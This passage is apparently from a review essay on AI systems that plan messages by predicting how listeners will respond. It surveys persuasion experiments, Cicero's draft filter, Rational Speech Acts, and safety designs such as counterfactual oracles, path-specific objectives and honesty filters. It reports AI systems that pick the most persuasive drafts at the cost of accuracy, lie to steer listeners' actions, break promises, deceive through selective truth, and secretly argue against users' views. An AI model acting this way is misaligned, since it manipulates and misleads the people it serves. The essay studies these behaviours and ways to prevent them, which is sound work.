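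### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Some replies are useful mainly because of what the user writes next. A clarifying question doesn't solve anything immediately, so a rater who sees only that reply may prefer a confident answer based on a wrong guess. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained assistants to take later messages into account. The reward for a reply is

MR(m) = E[R(h, m, f)]

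where h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, f is a possible continuation and R is the score of the whole conversation. E means the average over possible continuations. In training, the researchers estimated this average from three simulated continuations, each looking two turns ahead.

A second language model plays the user in these continuations. Unlike the assistant, it knows the goal, such as a finished article that would satisfy the user. The score depends on how close the result comes to that goal, with a bonus for being interactive, as judged by another language model, and a penalty for length. It therefore mostly measures benefit to the user, although some users may not want an interactive assistant.

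In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary assistant writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. A language model that judged only the immediate reply rated this answer above one that began by asking what the user wanted. The question rated higher when the replies were judged by simulated continuations of the conversation, because it led to code that passed every test.

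Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with different assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time.

The training also made the assistant more likely to ask for clarification it didn't need. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but also on 28 per cent of clear questions, up from about 10 per cent.

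This reward avoids one weakness of Cicero's training data. Wu and colleagues point out that recorded conversations show only which replies are correlated with good outcomes, while their method tries different replies at the same point in a conversation. Thanking someone for an agreement they never made would not get a higher reward just because real thank-yous usually follow agreements. The estimates can still be wrong, because the simulated user may respond differently from a person.

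The simulation is part of the training. Once trained, the assistant can simply write a reply, without simulating the user's response or comparing drafts.

### Sending the most persuasive reply

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a system much closer to Cicero's value filter. People in the UK discussed political issues with language models that argued for a given position, and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. Across three experiments, the researchers collected 76,977 responses on 707 issues.

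For some participants, the system generated at least 12 possible replies on each turn. A version of GPT-4o, trained to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion, scored the replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. The score did not account for accuracy or the person's interests.

| | Cicero's value filter | Persuasion system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts compared | 8 | 12 or 20 |
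| What it predicts | The recipient's orders this turn | The change in the person's opinion |
| Source of the predictions | Games between people, adjusted by piKL | 56,283 conversations between people and an AI |
| Selection rule | Sometimes discards the worst three | Always sends the best |

The persuasion system is much more selective than Cicero. If the scores follow a bell curve, sending the best of 12 drafts raises the expected score by 1.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 when Cicero discards the worst three of eight.

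Comparing people who did and did not get selected replies showed that selection increased the persuasive effect of open-source Llama models by 2.3 percentage points. With selection, the smaller of these models shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Nobody has run this kind of comparison on Cicero's filter, but Cicero's drafts may also have been too similar, since they all expressed the same intent.

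Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. The models became more accurate, but their persuasiveness rose by only 0.3 points, which is not a clear gain. Li and colleagues' training on messages from winning Diplomacy players is a similar kind of imitation, so this result is a reason to doubt that it would help a model win many more games.

Choosing persuasive replies lowered the share of the Llama models' claims rated accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more for a system that combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. About 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

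The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. Selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

True claims don't necessarily have an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on the models' instructions. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

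### How much influence do assistants have now?

AI systems can be very persuasive without choosing among drafts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems shifted people's opinions on UK policies by about 13 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. In a separate test where people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI increased donations by about 21p per person, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

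Most of the AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were bad at noticing which persuaders made false claims. This partly resembles how simulated Diplomacy players became friendlier to anyone who wrote to them a lot. A system can be very persuasive by making many claims, without predicting how a particular reader will respond, so strong persuasion is not good evidence that a system plans its messages.

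In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. The distinction is harder to apply when a reply makes more claims than most readers could check.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 opinion experiments, and the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

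Everyday chatbot use may influence people much less than a conversation arranged by researchers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into such a conversation.

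Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of these large effects outside studies. But the eight-week experiment involved only one policy, which users may seldom have raised. An assistant could have more influence on decisions that people bring to it themselves, such as whether to accept a job or take a medicine.

### What Diplomacy leaves out

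Cicero can plan in detail because it needs to consider only 35 moves for each player. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant about a job offer might accept it, negotiate, ask a friend or do nothing for a month. To make predictions manageable, Liang and colleagues allowed four choices, Wu and colleagues simulated two more turns of conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a single number.

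That number may not even predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act politically. A system that learns to change opinions may therefore be poor at changing behaviour, and vice versa.

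Training an assistant for the user's benefit also means relying on someone's approximation of that benefit, because a user's life has no agreed final score like the points in Diplomacy. The shopping score, for example, treats buying a cheap, suitable television as a success even if the customer didn't need one. A score based on similarity to a finished article would penalise an assistant that persuaded the writer to make a better argument.

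People may also be less guarded with an assistant than with a rival in Diplomacy. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

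In Diplomacy, by contrast, people were less willing to follow suggestions from Cicero than from each other, possibly because they distrusted AI players. The difference may depend on whether people think the AI wants something from them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot was less persuasive in political conversations when participants had first seen its persuasive aim and exact instructions. Training can give an assistant a tendency to persuade without anyone writing it into the instructions, so the developer may have no aim to disclose.

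Cicero had only 82 opponents in the online league and did not learn from their reactions. A developer who collects feedback from millions of people can detect much smaller effects of wording. If one wording wins approval 51 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the developer needs about 39,000 rated replies with each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Training on that much feedback could favour a wording whose effect no individual user would notice.

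Small effects can also add up when one assistant talks to many people. If an assistant with 10 million users shifted opinion on a policy by 1 percentage point, about 100,000 people would change sides. Copies of the same assistant may all push people in the same direction, while human persuaders often push in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

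## How can a designer permit, limit or prevent this kind of planning?

An assistant would explain things badly if a developer worried about influence on this scale stopped it from predicting how people will respond. A doctor who writes "twice a day" on a prescription, for example, should foresee that some patients will take both doses at breakfast, and write "every 12 hours" instead. The designer's problem is therefore how to allow this kind of prediction without also allowing the system to steer what people do.

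### Aiming to be understood

Rational Speech Acts, a mathematical model of conversation, helps separate the two aims. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate it with three faces, one of which belongs to the speaker's friend. One has a hat and glasses, one only glasses, and one neither. The speaker can say "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". People who hear "glasses" tend to pick the face with only glasses, although the word fits two faces.

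In the model, the speaker predicts how a listener who takes words literally would respond. After "glasses", this listener gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of one half. After "hat", the listener is certain. The speaker then chooses a message u to describe the true situation w with probability

P(u | w) ∝ exp(α · log L(w | u))

where L(w | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth after hearing u, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours informative messages. With α at 1, a speaker whose friend has both items says "hat" two-thirds of the time. A listener who knows this and hears "glasses" can therefore work out that there is a 75 per cent chance that the friend has no hat.

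This speaker has a response model, a score and a selection step, so it plans its messages. But the score depends only on whether the listener ends up believing the truth, not on what the listener does next. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) tested the model by asking people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a shape, or which shape a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 and 0.99, though a choice among three shapes is much simpler than most conversations.

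*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) simulates speakers who try to influence a listener's actions rather than beliefs. The listener chooses one of three objects, and each object's colour and shape add or subtract points. The speaker knows the points and can state a value, true or false, for one feature. All the simulated speakers are designed to help the listener do well, but they score messages differently.

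| What the speaker's score rewards | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Listener's points in this choice | Listener's points across all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The single best action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| The listener's average points | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Speakers that try to influence the listener's actions mostly say false things, even though they have no interests of their own. If a circle is the best object on offer and circles add 1 point, claiming that they add 2 makes the listener more likely to choose the circle. The false belief then leads the listener to choose worse objects in other choices.

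When the speakers had to pick one message for all nine possible objects, the two that aimed at actions told the truth more often, 44 and 53 per cent of the time. A speaker that always sent the message with the highest average points for the listener became completely truthful. So a designer can make lying less likely by scoring each message on many decisions the listener might face later. But the simulated listeners believed everything they heard, and real people might not.

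*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments with people that speakers balance truth against usefulness rather than always putting one first. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models in a similar game, in which they advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Reasoning before answering made the smaller models more helpful but often less honest, and many of their extra lies were useful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and still generally helpful, so the task did not require lying.

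### Scoring the listener's outcome

The simplest change to Cicero's value filter would be to score each draft by the recipient's expected value instead of Cicero's. In the earlier worked example, Cicero's expected value favours making Italy a firm offer over sending a vague reply, by 0.171 to 0.157. Italy does slightly better by refusing support, so its expected value favours the vague reply, by 0.157 to 0.155. (The gap is now too small to trigger the filter, so the designer would also have to lower the threshold.)

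This is easy in Diplomacy because the value network estimates every player's final score. No such estimate exists for listeners outside the game. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* similarly describes a helpful speaker as one who chooses the explanation that leads the listener to better actions, but it assumes that someone has already supplied a reward function specifying how good each action is for the listener.

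Suppose an assistant is advising a patient on whether to have an operation that would probably lengthen their life but end their career. If the developer decides how to weigh a longer life against a career, the assistant will push every patient towards the developer's answer. If the assistant infers the weights from the conversation, it can influence what the patient claims to want and then score itself by how well it satisfies those claims.

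A designer could score each draft for several imaginary patients with different priorities. A draft that explains both effects would serve all of them fairly well, while one that promotes the operation would serve only some. The answers would probably be longer, and someone would still have to choose the range of priorities.

### Limiting how strongly the system selects

Cicero's value filter discards the three lowest-scoring of eight drafts and picks one of the other five at random. This limits how much an error in the response model can change what Cicero sends. A surviving draft's chance of being picked rises from one in eight to one in five, so the filter can make a message at most 1.6 times as likely, whatever the scores. Always sending the highest-scoring of eight drafts can make a message up to eight times as likely.

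Suppose that 2 per cent of drafts contain a false promise, and that the response model wrongly rates these drafts above all others. With no selection, the system sends a false promise 2 per cent of the time. Cicero's rule, which discards three-eighths of the drafts, raises this to 3.2 per cent, and sending the top-rated draft raises it to 15 per cent. If the system wrote 80 drafts, the rate would stay at 3.2 per cent under Cicero's rule but reach 80 per cent if the system sent the top-rated draft.

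The limit works even if the designer doesn't know where the response model is wrong. But it restricts good messages as much as bad ones, so if only 2 per cent of drafts contain an important warning, the system will rarely send it. The limit also helps little if the language model already lies often.

One objection is that small changes compound over a conversation. After ten filtered messages, a particular sequence could be up to 1.6 to the power of 10, or about 110, times as likely as without the filter. Cicero's filter acts only about 15 per cent of the time, which slows the compounding, and a designer could also cap how often it acts in one conversation.

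### Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

A more radical approach is to stop the system from gaining anything through its listeners. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which receives a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Each time it answers a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure". If one happens, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the oracle's accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing, and its part is over before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

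R = I · S(F, o)

where

- I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not;
- F is the quantity that the question asks about, and o is the oracle's answer;
- S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an oracle that answers with the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)².

In the earlier bank example, this oracle would put the chance of failure at 10 per cent. It would gain nothing by predicting failure and starting a run, because it earns a score only if depositors never see the prediction.

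Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would earn 20 if nobody read the prediction, the trained oracle predicts 20. Publishing that prediction raises the profit to 26, so the prediction is wrong. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could instead predict 35 and be right, because 70 per cent of 20 plus 60 per cent of 35 is 35.

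So the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to use its forecasts to raise profits, but its answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. This is sometimes what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks about future risks hopes the prediction will help prevent them. A town can use a forecast of how many people would drown without a warning, even though the forecast will be wrong if the town acts on it.

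The design also restricts the questions people can ask. To ask whether a treatment works, they must be willing to test it during an erasure without seeing the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict what will happen once people read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so its users never lose an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests asking an AI to predict what would happen if its output had no influence. A second copy of the AI then judges whether revealing the prediction would cause harm, without changing the prediction. The second copy could warn the bank's regulators about a run, which a counterfactual oracle alone cannot do.

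### Ignoring effects that pass through the listener

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to ignore only some of an action's effects. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective scores each action as

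U(a, Z₀)

where a is the action and Z₀ is how the delicate part would develop if the system took some default action instead. The system can respond to the delicate part as it finds it, but gains nothing by changing it.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if its actions cannot move the person, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

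Cicero's value filter does almost the reverse, since it scores a message only by the effects it has through the recipient's beliefs. If a designer treated those beliefs as delicate and held the predicted response fixed, all eight drafts would get the same score and the filter would never remove any of them.

This would also prevent useful influence. Sahbane and colleagues tested a game in which a speaker knows which of three numbers is correct and a listener bets on one. The speaker earns points only through the listener's bet, and one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the listener. With a path-specific objective, no message could affect the speaker's score, so it had no incentive to lie or to tell the truth, and it learned nothing.

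A designer could avoid this by blocking fewer routes. For example, an assistant might get credit for improving a user's understanding of a medicine, but not for changing how much the user trusts the assistant. This requires a causal map of the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

A system can still influence people after a designer removes its incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. A path-specific objective, meant to remove that incentive, slowed the change in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Random recommendations also changed users' tastes to some extent.

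### Predicting effects without training on them

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that can forecast the effects of its own answers but is never trained on those effects. It is trained on a fixed set of data that distinguishes observed facts from people's claims, so that it learns to explain what people say without imitating it.

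A separate program decides which predictions to release. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. The program also handles self-fulfilling predictions. Either prediction about the bank, "it will survive" or "it will fail", is likely to come true once depositors read it, so the program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can check.

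An obvious worry is that the predictor might still acquire hidden goals and give misleading estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is how much training can increase that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm. The proof does not establish either of these, and Bengio and colleagues do not measure R or C in a trained system. They also exclude people who misuse an honest predictor, for example by asking which of several messages would be most persuasive and sending that one.

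### Restricting what the system can say

A designer can also restrict the messages without changing the score. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls a statement honest if the speaker believes its content. To apply this definition, a program would discard drafts that conflict with the system's own estimates, much as Cicero's correspondence filter discards drafts that conflict with its plan. That filter seems to have harmed Cicero's play little. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the expert who reviewed its self-play games found no blocked contradiction that would have helped it.

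The formal model in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its opposite. A language model may well hold neither belief when it invents a plausible detail, such as Cicero's girlfriend. A practical rule should therefore require some support for each claim, rather than only checking that the model doesn't believe the opposite.

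Checking statements one at a time also misses promises that go out of date, such as Cicero's promise about Bulgaria, which it makes sincerely and later breaks. The program could store each promise, compare it with every new plan, and either keep the promise or send a correction. Cicero would lose some profitable attacks by doing this, but an assistant would lose nothing by admitting that it can no longer send a promised reminder.

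Deception through selective truth is harder to prevent. Cicero may say only accurate things about Russia before attacking Venice. To catch this, the program has to predict what the listener will believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a simulated listener that treats each stated fact as very likely to be true and updates its beliefs to match. Comparing those beliefs with the facts can reveal a misleading omission. A designer who banned all response models would lose this check.

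Sahbane and colleagues tested a broader check, called shielding, which examines a speaker's whole policy. During training, the speaker can adopt a better policy only if it never deceives the listener, by the researchers' formal definition of deception. In the game with three numbers, the speaker learned to report the correct one. The check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in a very small game.

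If nobody can check the content reliably, the designer can shorten the list of possible answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a system restricted in this way a low-bandwidth oracle. An oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" has little room to manipulate anyone, but it can still make a prediction come true by announcing it. Combining several such oracles may also be unsafe. If two each supply half of a longer answer, and nobody can check the halves separately, they could together produce a message that is not on any approved list.

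### Keeping the predictions open to inspection

Because Cicero's parts are separate, a designer can record the predicted orders and score for every draft, and whether the filter discarded it. An auditor could then look for cases where Cicero discarded a draft that hinted at an attack and sent a friendly remark instead. These records would help settle the dispute over why Cicero reassured England in game 438141.

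An agent made of a single language model has no such record, and its written reasoning may not describe what determined its words. Experiments can provide some evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that changing what a recipient knows changes which messages a language model prefers, so the model uses that information. But the experiments did not identify a deceptive goal behind its choices. A model told to play a character who maximises profit concealed more even when concealment was bad for profit.

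A well-judged message also doesn't prove that the speaker calculated its effect. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) discusses the view that a speaker can be relevant without representing or computing relevance. Researchers can still describe the pattern of a model's choices without knowing how the model produces them. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits a version of Rational Speech Acts to language models' polite replies and estimates how much weight informing the listener and social aims each have in those replies. A developer could use such estimates to see whether a new round of training has shifted the balance.

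Separate parts make a system slower and harder to build, and a record of the selection step doesn't explain the drafts. If training has taught the language model to flatter, all eight drafts may be flattering, and the record will show only small differences between them. Bengio and colleagues try to go further by making their predictor break down difficult predictions into statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability. They concede that some of what the system has learned may be impossible to put into words.

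### Comparing the designs on one answer

Suppose a patient asks an assistant about a drug that would probably help them, and the assistant has drafted three replies. Draft A explains the benefits and the side effects, and 60 per cent of such patients would take the drug after reading it. Draft B is true but leaves out the side effects, and 80 per cent would take it. Draft C falsely says there are no side effects, and 90 per cent would take it. (These numbers are invented.)

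| Design | Draft sent |
|---|---|
| Send the draft with the best predicted effect on the patient's health | C |
| Discard the draft with the worst predicted effect on health, then choose at random | B or C |
| Ignore all effects that pass through the patient's beliefs | A, B or C at random |
| Discard false drafts, then send the one with the best predicted effect on health | B |
| Send the draft that gives the patient the most accurate beliefs about the drug | A |

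A counterfactual oracle could estimate how common the side effects are, but it would not choose among these drafts. Recording the assistant's predictions would let a reviewer see that it preferred B to A because it predicted more patients would take the drug, but would not change which draft it sends.

Only the design that scores the patient's understanding will reliably send draft A, and it needs a response model to do so. It also needs someone to decide which beliefs matter, since few patients want to know everything about a drug. Understanding is not always enough, however. If someone is about to take a dangerous overdose, most people would want the assistant to choose the words most likely to stop them. A designer could allow this for a short, published list of emergencies and still discard false drafts.
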